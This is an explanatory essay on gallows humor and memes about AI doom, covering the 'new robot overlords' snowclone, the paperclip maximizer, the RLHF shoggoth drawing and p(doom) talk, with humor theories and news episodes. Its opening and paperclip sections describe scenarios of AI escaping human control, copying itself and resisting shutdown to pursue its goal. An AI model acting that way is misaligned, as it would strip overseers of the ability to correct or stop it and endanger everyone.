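# Gallows humor, memes and ironic detachment about AI catastrophe

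## The jokes people make about AI doom and where they come from

People respond with quips, pictures and catchphrases to the idea that advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future from humanity. The best-known joke comes from a cartoon about ants and predates any machine that could plausibly do either. Others began among people who work on AI and fear it, and have since appeared on laptop stickers, in newspaper columns and in the name of a rock band's record label.

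AI doom is an informal name for the claim that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) sets out the two routes to catastrophe that people who make this claim usually describe. In the first, people could use very capable systems to build biological weapons or wreck infrastructure. In the second, the systems could escape human control, copy themselves and resist shutdown, perhaps after a period in which AI improves AI faster than anyone can follow.

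Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10 to 20%, and at more than half when he sets aside what other experts think. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Such estimates reached a far larger public in September 2026, when Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team that works on keeping AI systems in line with human intentions, backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within ten years above 10%.

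Many people reject all this. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, called Coxon's claim "absolutely preposterous". Other critics question the motives behind the warnings. Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), in Jacobin, treats extinction talk as a way for insiders to make their own work sound supremely important, while the damage AI already does gets less attention. Serazio (2026) made a related argument to Fortune's business readers in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. These arguments about motives don't establish how large the risk is.

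Nobody has a scientific way to settle the odds, and Hinton has said that anyone who offers a figure is making a wild guess. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median estimate for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was 5% and the mean was 14.4%. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part, and complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions came from a "doomer" perspective. IT Brew (2024) began its news story about the survey with a "Phew" over the 5%, then asked whether 5% was good or bad. The joke works because hardly anyone knows how to feel about a risk of that size.

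### Some terms

Gallows humor is joking about a death or disaster that threatens the joker too. In March 2023 someone on Twitter (now X) rewrote an old joke about a depressed clown. In the new version, a patient can't sleep because companies are building AIs that will kill everyone, and the therapist recommends a talk by a great AI safety researcher who has a plan. Know Your Meme's *Shoggoth with Smiley Face* preserves the post, which stops at the patient's "but doctor", leaving readers who know the clown version to work out that the patient is the researcher and has no plan.

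Ironic detachment lets a speaker talk about a threat without committing to believing in it or denying it. Brian Phillips kept up this tone at length in The Ringer's *The AI Apocalypse Bracket* (2026), which used a sports-style tournament bracket to settle the question of doom. He observed that the possibly imminent death of everyone on earth had been "pretty big news" that week. He also satirized the US government, doubting that it would impose meaningful regulation on a Goldfish cracker, let alone on AI companies.

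A meme is an image, phrase or format that people copy, alter and pass on. One of the oldest memes about AI doom is a single sentence.

### The overlords

In "Deep Space Homer", a 1994 episode of *The Simpsons*, Homer Simpson flies on a space shuttle and breaks open an ant colony. One ant floats close to the camera, and the newsreader Kent Brockman mistakes it for a giant. He tells viewers that a master race of space ants has captured the craft and that nothing can stop them, then says, "And I for one welcome our new insect overlords." He offers, as a trusted TV personality, to help round up other people to toil in the ants' underground sugar caves.

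People often credit the line "I, for one, welcome our new insect overlords" to *Empire of the Ants*, a 1977 horror film with Joan Collins. Today I Found Out's *Where the Expression "I For One Welcome Our New X Overlords" Came From* confirms, from a viewing of the whole film, that the line isn't in it. Collins's character, controlled by the queen ant's pheromones, only tells her companions that they must obey and help the ants. Know Your Meme's *I, For One, Welcome Our New Insect Overlords* credits the film in its opening sentence but withdraws the credit a few lines later.

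The sentence spread as a template, with other words in place of the insects. Linguists call a fill-in-the-blank phrase like this a snowclone. The Snowclone Database's *snowclones at BarCamp San Diego* treats many varied search results as evidence that a phrase has become one, and the overlords sentence easily met that test. In January 2004 a member of the forum MetaFilter welcomed "our new telepathic parrot overlords" after reading about animal communication. The next day the linguist Mark Liberman confirmed another blogger's count of 1,940 Google hits for the sentence with a single word in the blank. Liberman (2004), in *I, for one, welcome our new *, overlords*, found another 442 with two words, 235 with three and 38 with four. He suggested, not very seriously, that someone chart the fillers to learn about the "mythic fears of the net".

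Robots were one of many things people put in the phrase, alongside llamas, Linux and the Democratic Party. The robot version appeared when machines made the news. The humor site Cracked welcomed robotic dogs in 2008, and a National Public Radio news blog used the robot version in 2010 for a post about the dangers of satellite navigation. In February 2011 IBM's question-answering computer Watson played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* against its two most famous champions, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter. Salon's *“Jeopardy” confirms our darkest technology fears* (2011) opened with a joke about "our robot overlords" during the match. On the last night Jennings, who had once won 74 games in a row, wrote "I for one welcome our new computer overlords" beneath his final answer.

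Anyone who uses the line assumes that the newcomer will win and that resistance is pointless, then plays the coward who switches sides early. The joke is on the speaker, or people like the speaker, and hardly ever on the machine. Most people who use it forget that the giant ants in the original scene don't exist. Brockman surrenders to a harmless mistake, which is close to what some psychologists call a benign violation, something that seems threatening and acceptable at the same time. Jennings, though, had really lost. The same words suit both a skeptic making fun of panic and a worried person trying to concede with some grace.

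Jennings seems to have been only partly joking. In an essay for Slate, he described himself and Rutter as the first knowledge workers to lose their jobs to the new generation of "thinking" machines, and was sure they wouldn't be the last. The essay ends happily, at least until the system becomes sentient and works out the nuclear launch codes, which he figured was years away. CIO Australia said Jennings was joking, "but not by much."

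### The paperclips

The paperclip joke comes from a philosophical argument. In 2003 Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, imagined a superintelligent machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as it can. The machine has nothing against people, but they might switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips, and their bodies contain atoms that could become paperclips. Techopedia quotes Bostrom making the point about atoms and asking anyone who trusts the off-switch where the one for the entire internet is. Bostrom argues that a machine can be very good at reaching a goal without any sense of whether the goal is worth reaching. A silly goal makes this easier to see, because turning the universe into paperclips is clearly neither malice nor progress.

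The silliness also made the argument easy to joke about. Someone combined it with Clippy, the animated paperclip that used to interrupt Microsoft Office users with offers of help. Know Your Meme's *AI / Artificial Intelligence* includes a version in which Clippy remarks that you look like a human being, then says it will break you down into atoms and reassemble them into paper clips.

In 2017 the game designer Frank Lantz turned the scenario into *Universal Paperclips*, a browser game that consists of little more than text, numbers and buttons. The player is the AI. At first each click makes one paperclip, and the player sets the price and buys more wire. The player then automates the clicking, accumulates money and computing power, uses up the Earth, and finally turns all the matter in the universe into paperclips. The joke is more on the player than on any machine, because the player chooses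 to destroy everything for the pleasure of watching a number go up.

In other jokes, the target depends on the politics of the person joking. In MetaFilter's *Can We Stop Runaway A.I.?* (2023), a forum discussion, one member answered the paperclip scenario with dialogue from the comic novelist Douglas Adams, in which a drinks machine struggles to understand what tea is. Another member wrote that the problem was management and ownership, not the technology. A column in the newspaper To Vima listed the manufacture of paperclips "to the exclusion of all other human wants" among the powers that AI would receive only after people had tested it repeatedly. The column uses the paperclips to mock people whose fear of AI goes beyond common sense.

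### The shoggoth

On December 30, 2022, a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Twitter user @TetraspaceWest posted a crude drawing of two nearly identical monsters covered in eyes and tentacles, one of them wearing a smiley-face mask. The unmasked monster is labeled "GPT-3", the name of an OpenAI language model. The masked monster's label adds "RLHF", short for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's judgments of a model's answers to train it toward the answers they prefer.

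The monsters in the drawing are shoggoths, from H. P. Lovecraft's novella *At the Mountains of Madness*, in which an ancient civilization creates them as slaves and they bring about its ruin. @TetraspaceWest drew them in reply to a post that said humans couldn't accept the truth about GPT-3 and had therefore modified it. People who share the drawing assume that this kind of training changes a model's manners but leaves the thing underneath as alien as it was. The joke is mainly on the company that supplies the mask and on users who feel better once it's in place.

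In *Shoggoth with Smiley Face*, Goujon and Ricci followed the creature through 1,271 posts and 630 images. They found a forerunner in 2015, when a Reddit user saw a many-eyed image from one of Google's neural networks and asked whether the network had created a shoggoth. They write that people could show they belonged by sharing the 2022 drawing or owning the mug, sticker or soft toy, because getting the joke required recognizing both Lovecraft and the technical acronyms. The drawing also served as a teaching aid. A more elaborate version from February 2023 used arrows to match three parts of the monster to three stages of training, and Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, used it to explain the process in a post that drew nearly 700,000 views.

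The shoggoth meme soon reached outsiders. Elon Musk posted a shoggoth that drew 72,000 likes before he deleted it. The reporter Kevin Roose, in an article excerpted as Genetic Literacy Project's *What is the Shoggoth?* (2023), asked an AI executive about the odd sticker on his laptop, which the executive called "the most important meme in A.I."

Once the shoggoth meme was famous, people used it in other arguments. An account that campaigns for faster AI development asked, "What if the real shoggoth was the doomers we made along the way?" The joke turns the people warning about AI into the monster. In *Behold the AI shoggoth*, Farrell and Shalizi argued that markets and bureaucracies are much older cousins of language models, so people have been living among shoggoths for a long time.

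### The party question

Mathematicians write the probability of rain as P(rain). P(doom) applies the same notation to the end of the world, and much of the humor comes from the mismatch between the notation and the subject. A commenter used the term in 2009 on LessWrong, a forum where people were already arguing about AI risk. It spread among researchers as half-serious shorthand before newspapers picked it up in 2023.

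By then it was also small talk. In *The doom scale*, Levin describes a house party in a San Francisco mansion where a researcher at a big AI company asked for her doom estimate as if he were discussing weekend plans. A product manager in the group said hers was 35 and the researcher's was around 60, but added that he had just bought a Tesla, so perhaps he didn't really believe it. Levin, who works at an AI startup, said maybe 20 and attributed that to being an optimist.

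Asking for someone's p(doom) assumes that everyone should have one. Insiders who joke about it are mostly laughing at their own habit of putting a number on anything, including their own deaths. Outsiders make fun of the insiders, as when a Business Insider reporter joked that people who seemed to be asking about p(doom) might really have been looking for the "pee room". The Spectator's *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries* calls this way of talking pseudo-scientific.

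The two audiences differ partly in how they understand the same words. Inside a lab, Axios explained, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. To everyone else it sounds like Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. People also laughed when Hubinger wrote, without joking, that he and his colleagues earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. He ended the sentence with an exclamation mark, which Phillips found "inexpressibly poignant". Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, thought Hubinger had passed on the news like "a fun little factoid".

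### Absurd, likely or neither

It's usually easy to tell whom one of these jokes mocks but harder to tell what the teller believes, though some tellers make that clear.

Hamiel clearly thinks AI doom is absurd. He wishes the extinction scenario would go extinct, and compares the way it keeps returning to a phoenix rising from a sewer. Jokes like this nearly always target the person giving the warning, because the joker doesn't believe in the danger and thinks that person has been fooled. The mockery can be as simple as laughter. At a talk by the technology critic Paris Marx, Wennerberg asked why activists who fear extinction and protesters who oppose data centers have so little to do with each other, and the audience laughed at the question. Marcus, who has often criticized the AI industry's promises, complained that many people in and around AI scoff at even discussing p(doom).

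Other tellers seem to think doom is likely. The therapist joke makes little sense unless its author at least understands the despair of someone who has looked for a plan and found none. A commenter on Know Your Meme's shoggoth page went further and denied that the picture was a joke. The commenter expected most laypeople to take it as facetious, but said that it and its variants were "entirely unironic attempts to communicate what these systems are", and ended by saying that humanity is not on track to survive. Someone with this view sees the monster as close to a technical diagram and finds it funny that everyone else thinks it's a cartoon.

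Some people who joke about AI doom won't or can't make clear what they believe. Phillips mocked Coxon, Hubinger, Congress and the chief executives in turn, and his p(doom) is hard to guess from those passages. The researcher with the Tesla had put his at around 60 percent, but the product manager still wondered whether he believed it. A shared picture is no better evidence of belief than a remark at a party. Goujon and Ricci grouped their images by visual similarity, which can show how a meme changed but not whether the people posting it were afraid.

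Wennerberg accepts that people who warn of AI doom are sincere, but he suspects that some of them get a thrill they can't admit to from picturing themselves in a war against the machines. He is guessing at strangers' feelings from the tone of their writing, but the guess fits the fact that several of the best jokes about AI doom came from people who fear it.

Jokes about AI doom may change how tellers and listeners feel about the danger, whatever the tellers believe. People make three claims about this effect. The coping claim is that joking helps people bear the threat. The trivialization claim is that a joke makes the threat seem smaller than a serious account would. The awareness claim is that jokes warn people who would ignore the warning in any other form.

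## Theories of why a catastrophe can be funny

The reason people laugh at a joke about AI doom partly determines whether it comforts them, makes the danger seem smaller or warns them. Philosophers have argued about what makes things funny since Plato. Most of their theories concern humor in general, but Sigmund Freud wrote a short essay about people who joke on the way to their own deaths.

### Freud's condemned man

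Freud's *Humour* (1927) starts with a criminal being led to the gallows on a Monday who remarks, "Well, the week's beginning nicely." Freud wanted to explain why both the criminal and anyone who hears him take pleasure in the remark.

Freud found the listener's pleasure easier to explain. Someone who watches a man go to his death expects him to rage or despair, and prepares to feel some of the same emotion. When the man jokes instead, the listener no longer needs the emotion, and Freud thought the effort saved turns into pleasure. He called the listener's response an echo of what happens in the joker.

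According to Freud, the joker refuses to let reality hurt him and treats its blows as chances for enjoyment. Freud credited this to the super-ego, the part of the mind that takes over the parents' role after childhood. The super-ego is usually harsh, but in humor it looks at the frightened self as a kindly adult looks at a child who is upset about something trivial, and presents the dangerous world as "nothing but a game for children". Freud conceded that the super-ego is serving an illusion here, but he still admired humor because it spares people suffering while leaving them sane, unlike some of the other methods he listed for avoiding suffering.

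Freud also imagined the criminal saying instead that it doesn't matter if a fellow like him is hanged, because the world won't come to an end. He thought this wise and true but not at all humorous, because the man has accepted his situation. "Humour is not resigned; it is rebellious," he wrote. People who expect AI doom can't use the wise version, since they think the human world will come to an end, but they can still use the joke.

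"I, for one, welcome our new robot overlords" sounds resigned, but Freud would probably have heard a refusal in it, because the speaker acts out a surrender without showing the fear that should go with it. His essay fits the joke about the AI safety researcher in the therapist's office even better, because whoever wrote it made a hopeless position funny. It fits the shoggoth sticker less well if the owner mainly wants to mock an AI company, since Freud put jokes that serve aggression in a separate and less dignified class. He also thought that gallows humor never produces hearty laughter, and that many people can't enjoy it even when someone else supplies it.

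Freud offered no experiment to support his theory that humor shifts emphasis from the ego to the super-ego, and no one can observe such a shift. But his account of how the listener responds doesn't depend on that shift. It implies that someone who hears a frightened person joke about AI doom should feel less distress than someone who hears the same person despair.

### Relief, superiority and incongruity

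Release theories, also called relief theories, explain laughter as an outlet for mental energy. Lippitt, in *Humour and Release*, calls Freud's the best known. If these theories are right, jokes about AI doom should work best on people who are already tense about it and do little for people who have never thought about it. Hatzithomas (2024), in *Play-mirth theory*, notes that hardly any psychologist or philosopher still regards laughter as merely a way to burn off spare nervous energy. Newer versions describe a rapid drop in anxiety instead, which is easier to believe but doesn't explain why people laugh at a pun that never made them anxious.

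Superiority theorists think people laugh because they feel a sudden triumph over someone. This fits much of the mockery around AI doom. Hamiel can feel superior to people who believe in extinction, and people who share the shoggoth can feel superior to users who trust the smiley face. The theory fits Ken Jennings's self-mockery much less well. Thomas Hobbes, the 17th-century philosopher most associated with the theory, allowed that people laugh at their own past follies, but Jennings made fun of himself while he was still losing to Watson. Hatzithomas lists self-deprecating jokes among the kinds of humor that superiority can't explain.

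Most scholars explain humor by incongruity, a clash between what people expect and what they get. Jokes about AI doom are full of such clashes. An AI destroys the universe to make paperclips, or party guests exchange odds of extinction as small talk. An incongruity theorist would expect these jokes to amuse believers and skeptics alike, since both can see that paperclips are an odd reason for the universe to end.

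Incongruity is hard to define. Warren and McGraw (2016), in *Differentiating what is humorous from what is not*, found at least four meanings in the literature: surprise, juxtaposition, atypicality and violation. They argued that incongruity by itself doesn't separate funny things from unfunny ones under any of these definitions. Surprise explains the overlords line especially poorly, because people have repeated it since 1994 and listeners usually see it coming. To separate surprise from other ingredients, the two researchers had an actor toss candy at participants during a supposed language exercise, either without explanation or after apologizing and announcing that the candy was coming (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2016). This was the last of six studies with more than 1,200 participants in total, mostly undergraduates.

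An earlier paper, *Benign Violations* (McGraw and Warren, 2010), argues more bluntly against all three families of theories that killing a loved one by accident would be incongruous, assert superiority and release pent-up aggression, but hardly anyone would find it funny. The same argument applies to AI doom. An AI killing everyone to make paperclips would be about as incongruous as an event can get, and a theory of humor has to explain why the joke is funny when the event wouldn't be.

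### Benign violations

McGraw and Warren build on *A Theory of Humor* (Veatch, 1998), which proposed that a person finds a situation funny when it breaks some principle the person cares about and yet seems acceptable. McGraw and Warren propose that humor occurs when, and only when, three conditions hold. The person must see a violation, meaning something that threatens their sense of how the world ought to be. They must also see the situation as benign, or okay, and they must make both judgments at the same time.

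According to benign violation theory, a violation can seem benign for any of three reasons: another norm permits what the first one forbids, the person doesn't care much about the broken norm, or the violation feels far away.

They tested these ideas with stories about immoral behavior. In one, a dying man tells his son to do whatever he wishes with the remains, and the son snorts the ashes. A research assistant watched 73 people read either this story or one in which the son buries the ashes. Of those who read about the son snorting the ashes, 32% smiled or laughed, compared with 8% of those who read about the burial. In another experiment, 92% of students who never went to church were amused by a church that raffled off a Hummer, compared with 62% of churchgoers. About two-thirds of each group were also disgusted.

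The theory requires a violation, and Jennings's use of the overlords line has at least two. The speaker announces that machines will now run human affairs, which most people think humans should run themselves. He also deserts his own side in a war, which most people think is wrong, and he does it immediately, publicly and in the polite tone of a workplace welcome.

For the joke to work, the treachery must also seem acceptable. Good sportsmanship requires a beaten contestant to congratulate the winner, so the treachery is also polite. Few viewers care deeply whether humans remain the best at quiz shows. The overlords are imaginary too, since Watson could answer trivia questions but couldn't force anyone to work for it.

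The listener then has to keep both readings in mind. Someone who notices only the courtesy will miss the joke, while someone who notices only that a man is welcoming the enslavement of humanity will be appalled or wonder what's wrong with him.

The line can stop being funny when the threat feels too serious or when there is no threat. If an AI system had seized a country's power grid and a government minister read out the same sentence as official policy, viewers could no longer take it as harmless. For one listener, having lost a job to a machine that morning could be enough to spoil the joke. If someone says the line to a new office printer, there is no threat, and little makes it funny except the listener's fondness for *The Simpsons*. McGraw and Warren's favorite comparison is tickling, which stops being funny when the tickler gets rough or stops.

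McGraw laughed when he heard about a toddler who chain-smoked, but stopped when he saw the video, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Think Immoral Behavior Is Funny*. The facts were the same, but the video made the child seem real to him.

### How near the danger feels

Psychological distance is how close or far away something feels. Its four commonly accepted forms are time, space, social closeness and hypotheticality, which is how real or likely the thing is. AI doom is hypothetical, and for people who expect it in 30 years it's also remote in time. But it has no social distance, because the victims would include the joker, the listener and everyone they know.

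McGraw, Warren and colleagues (2012) argued in *Too Close for Comfort, or Too Far to Care?* that distance should make a terrible event funnier by reducing the threat, which fits the comedians' old saying that tragedy plus time makes comedy. But they argued that distance should make a minor mishap less funny, because it poses little threat to begin with. They asked 87 students whether an accident was more likely to be humorous if it happened five years ago or yesterday. Five years ago was the choice of 99% for being hit by a car, but only 18% for a stubbed toe.

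The pattern also held for social distance. In one study, students read about a young woman who had donated money by text message without realizing that she would be charged. They found a loss of $1,880 funnier when they imagined her as a stranger than as a close friend, but a loss of $50 funnier when they imagined her as a friend.

Hypotheticality matters most for AI doom, but the evidence for its effect is weaker. McGraw and colleagues showed 67 students a picture of a man with a finger poking out through his eye socket and told them it came from a website of either real or faked photographs. On a scale from 0 to 5, the students rated the picture's humor at 1.50 when told it was fake and 1.01 when told it was real, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They found a picture of a man with a frozen beard reliably funnier when they thought it was real. Thinking that a horror isn't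 real may make it funnier, but in this study it didn't make the horror very funny.

In *The Rise and Fall of Humor*, McGraw, Williams and Warren (2014) had people rate jokes about Hurricane Sandy before, during and after it hit the US East Coast in October 2012. The jokes became funnier, reached a peak and then became less funny, all within 100 days. The idea that comedy is tragedy plus time doesn't explain the later decline. The researchers called the peak a sweet spot, when people felt far enough from the destruction to be safe but still close enough to find it somewhat threatening.

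This fits benign violation theory well, but the fall at the end could also be because topical jokes go stale. The theory also doesn't predict when the peak will come, so the researchers had to find it by asking people.

AI doom would go through the sweet spot in the opposite direction, since it approaches from the future. Someone who has always considered it science fiction may find the jokes too unthreatening to be very funny. If that person begins to take the danger seriously, perhaps after reading about Jacob Coxon's resignation, the same jokes should become funnier. If the danger keeps getting closer, they should become less funny, and eventually someone will object that they are "too soon", even though the catastrophe hasn't happened yet. People would reach these points at different times, so a joke that one person has just started to enjoy could already be unbearable to another.

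That forecast assumes that distance makes a threat less frightening, which isn't always true. *Sadness Shifts to Anxiety Over Time and Distance From the National Tragedy* examined tweets about the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. As people got further from the shooting in time and space, they used fewer words of sadness but more words about anxiety and causes. A distant catastrophe may leave people less sad but more preoccupied with what causes such events. Someone worried about what AI might do in 2040 could react similarly.

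The prediction that distance makes a catastrophe funnier fits people who fear AI doom less well, since they joke about it even though the danger presumably feels closer to them than to anyone else. Freud's condemned man is the extreme example. He is to be hanged that day, so distance can't explain why he finds his own remark funny. A defender of benign violation theory needs another explanation, perhaps that people ordinarily comment on how their week is going, which makes his remark perfectly acceptable as small talk.

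### Monsters without menace

The philosopher Noël Carroll drew a similar idea from horror films. He set it out in a 1999 essay, reprinted in *Beyond Aesthetics* (2001), and returned to it in a magazine article, *Horror and comedy* (2020). His best example is the actor Glenn Strange, who played Frankenstein's monster in a 1944 horror film and again in *Abbott and Costello Meet Frankenstein* (1948). The makeup, costume and walk were the same in both films, but audiences were supposed to be frightened by the monster in the first and laugh at him in the second.

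Carroll's explanation starts with horror monsters, which have to be both dangerous and impure, in the sense that they violate the categories people use to sort the world. A zombie is both living and dead, and a werewolf is both human and beast. This impurity is also an incongruity, which comedy requires. Comedy also requires that the audience isn't anxious. Without the danger, the monster is still odd enough to laugh at. Carroll cites a 1965 stand-up routine about how slowly the Mummy and Frankenstein's monster walk, in which the comedian concludes that anyone they catch deserves it.

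A comic character can also become frightening if it is made dangerous. A clown that eats people belongs in a horror film. Clippy, the Microsoft Office assistant, is funny as a destroyer of worlds because most people remember it as a nuisance they could close with one click. A version that controlled a few factories and that nobody could close would be frightening instead.

The shoggoth fits Carroll's account closely. It is a mass of eyes and tentacles that talks like a helpful assistant. He would call that impure, and he would expect people to laugh at it when they feel no menace. Yet some of the people who share the picture think it describes a real danger. This is consistent with the account if it covers only what people feel while looking at a crude drawing, not what they believe about AI. Someone can be certain that smoking kills and still smile at a cartoon about it. On this reading,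 people's laughter is very weak evidence of how great they think the risk is.

Carroll points out that the Bond villain Goldfinger, armed with nuclear devices, is frightening without being disgusting. The same is true of the paperclip machine, so it isn't a monster in Carroll's sense. It makes a poor horror villain, which may be part of why people find it so easy to joke about.

### Objections to benign violation theory

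Veatch held that a single counterexample refutes a theory like this one, whether it is something funny that lacks one of the conditions or something unfunny that meets them all. Critics have offered both kinds. Hatzithomas cites research on benign masochism, the enjoyment of unpleasant but safe experiences, many of which are benign violations that nobody laughs at. Absurd humor, on the other hand, often makes people laugh without any obvious violation. McGraw and Warren say that a pun is funny because it breaks a rule of language, but people break such rules all the time, usually without being funny.

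A more serious complaint is that "benign" may be a label people apply after they've laughed. If someone laughs at a joke about extinction, a supporter of the theory can say that it must have seemed benign. If someone doesn't laugh, the supporter can say that it was too threatening, or not threatening enough. Used this way, the theory fits any reaction, so it can't predict who will laugh. *Does a stronger moral identity lead to a more reserved sense of humor?* is broadly favorable to the theory but concedes that the boundaries of "benign" are hard to determine.

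One of the 2010 experiments is open to this complaint. McGraw and Warren found that 44% of people who could see the ash-snorting as both wrong and not wrong had smiled or laughed, compared with 13% of the others. But they asked about right and wrong after the reading, when anyone who had just laughed at a man snorting his father's ashes had a motive to find it acceptable. The meaning of "violation" can stretch in the same way. The funniest of their first four stories was about a sausage company that hires a rabbi to promote its pork. It made 62% of readers laugh, although only 21% thought that anyone had done anything wrong. The theory can explain this result if the rabbi breaks some rule other than a moral one, but it is nearly always possible to find such a rule.

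McGraw and Warren have a good reply. In other experiments, they changed how benign a story seemed before anyone could laugh at it. Some students first plotted two points far apart on a graph, which was meant to create a vague sense of distance, while others plotted two points close together. Both groups then read about a man who has sex with a supermarket chicken before cooking it. The story amused 73% of those who had plotted distant points and 39% of the others. Labelling the story benign only after people laughed can't explain that difference. However, only 40 people read the story, and plotting points on a graph differs greatly from changing one's beliefs about AI. To apply the theory fairly to jokes about AI doom, a researcher would have to measure how threatening people find AI before showing them any jokes.

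Kant and Norman (2019), in *You Must Be Joking!*, object that the theory covers the joke and the person hearing it but not the person telling it. People often disagree about whether something is funny, and their disagreement can depend on who said it. In research they cite, workers were more likely to regard a sexual or sexist joke as harassment if it came from a manager rather than a coworker. Reactions to the overlords line should also depend on the speaker. It was gracious coming from Jennings, who had just lost, but could sound like a threat or a boast coming from the head of an AI company. Listeners with no say in what the company does would have the least reason to call it benign.

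Hatzithomas would rather replace the theory. He argues that people find something funny when it quickly becomes less serious and the change suits what they want at that moment, whether fun or relief. He tested this by asking 104 students to recall jokes that had worked or failed and 150 to respond to material he had varied. The results supported his account, though "less serious" may be as loose a term as "benign".

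### What the joke does to the listener

These theories predict different feelings after hearing a joke about AI doom, and the predictions depend largely on whether the listener was already afraid.

Of these theories, relief theory predicts the most benefit for a frightened listener, who should come away calmer without changing their beliefs. A person who puts p(doom) at 10% can laugh, feel better and still put it at 10%. Freud went further. He thought the joker's mind presents the danger as a children's game. If the listener's experience copies the joker's, the danger should look smaller to the listener too, at least for a moment.

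On superiority theory, a joke changes what the listener thinks of other people, so two jokes about the same catastrophe could have opposite effects on listeners. Laughing at the prophets of doom may make someone trust their warnings less, while laughing at an AI company's smiley-face mask may make them trust the company's reassurances less, which could make the danger seem larger. Incongruity theory predicts neither effect. The listener notices a mismatch, such as the researcher who put the chance of doom at about 60% and bought a Tesla, and may or may not worry about it afterward.

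Benign violation theory allows humor to either ease or raise concern. Warren, Barsky and McGraw (2018), in *Humor, Comedy, and Consumer Behavior*, argue that humor can lead people to see a threatening situation as okay, but can also lead them to see something wrong in a situation that had looked normal. Laughing at the shoggoth might relax someone who is terrified of AI, or it might lead someone who thinks of chatbots as pleasant office assistants to notice something threatening about them. According to the same review, a funny message can attract more attention but can also seem less important. McGraw and various colleagues have tested the latter effect with humorous complaints and public service ads.

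McGraw and Warren think laughter also signals to everyone nearby that a violation is "indeed okay", so a roomful of people laughing about extinction could reassure someone who hasn't heard the joke. Their own data give some reason for caution, because most of the students who laughed in one experiment were still disgusted. The experiment used two versions of a story about a man who uses his kitten for sexual pleasure. Far more students were amused when the kitten seemed content than when it whined, but in both versions 72% called the behavior wrong and 94% were disgusted.

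The shoggoth drawing could help decide between McGraw and Warren's theory and Hatzithomas's. If a newcomer laughs at the drawing and leaves more worried about AI than before, McGraw and Warren can easily explain why, because the joke revealed a violation the newcomer had missed. Hatzithomas holds that a joke must end with a less serious meaning than it began with, so he would need to find something in the drawing that became less serious. The best candidate is probably the company's claim to have the monster under control.

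## Jokes about AI doom as observed in public life

On March 30, 2023, reporters at the White House laughed at a prediction that everyone on Earth would die. A stenographer marked each laugh, so the transcript shows which words they were laughing at.

### A question at the White House

The prediction came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He had just argued in Time magazine that a pause in AI development wouldn't be enough and that the world should shut it all down. An open letter, whose signers included technology executives and AI researchers, had called for the pause.

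Peter Doocy of Fox News started with the letter, saying that a thousand of the world's smartest people saw profound risks in AI and wanted the government to regulate it. Karine Jean-Pierre, the press secretary, replied that the administration had published principles the previous October and that a "comprehensive process" was under way. Doocy then quoted Yudkowsky's claim that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked whether she agreed that this "does not sound good".

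The official transcript, available online from The American Presidency Project, has "(Laughter.)" after that question and at three later points. Jean-Pierre laughed too and remarked on Doocy's delivery. Doocy tried again, saying, "It sounds crazy. But is it?" She returned to the comprehensive process, which she mentioned five times in all. When she called his questions dramatic, he asked what could be more dramatic than everyone on Earth dying, and the room laughed again. She thanked him for the drama and moved on. The next reporter asked about Evan Gershkovich, an American journalist whom Russia had just detained, and apologized for raising "a little more serious topic".

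The transcript doesn't establish that the reporters thought the warning was silly. "Does not sound good" is itself a joke, and people would probably laugh at such an understatement about any horror. Some reporters may also have enjoyed watching a press secretary get stuck. The joke didn't obviously prevent Doocy from getting an answer, since Jean-Pierre had already given the same one to his sober question about the letter. The next reporter's apology is better evidence of how people in the room ranked the two subjects. But it may have been only a polite way to change the mood, and Gershkovich's detention had actually happened.

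The laughter did help spread the warning. Mediaite's *Fox’s Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room* treated the exchange as a comic triumph, and *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks* (Asher, 2023), in The Independent, put the press secretary's laugh in its headline. People who would never have opened Yudkowsky's essay therefore came across its main claim in a funny story about a press briefing. People can cite this case to argue that jokes raise awareness of AI doom or that they trivialize it, but neither side can say what the readers thought afterward.

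### Late-night television in 2026

Jacob Coxon's post on resigning from Anthropic in September 2026 passed 100 million views within days, far more than similar warnings from others who had left AI companies. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares it with Jan Leike's 2024 post on leaving OpenAI, which drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, which drew roughly 1 million. After Coxon's post, Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk from AI "scary as hell", and a former Treasury minister in Britain called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Coxon himself compared AI development to *The Terminator* (CBS News, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*, 2026), a film that skeptics usually bring up to make fun of people like him.

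Lichtenberg attributes the attention Coxon received to timing rather than to a better argument than the others had. Most Americans had turned against the building of data centers earlier that year. He also suggests an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so 100 million views are little evidence of whether Coxon is right.

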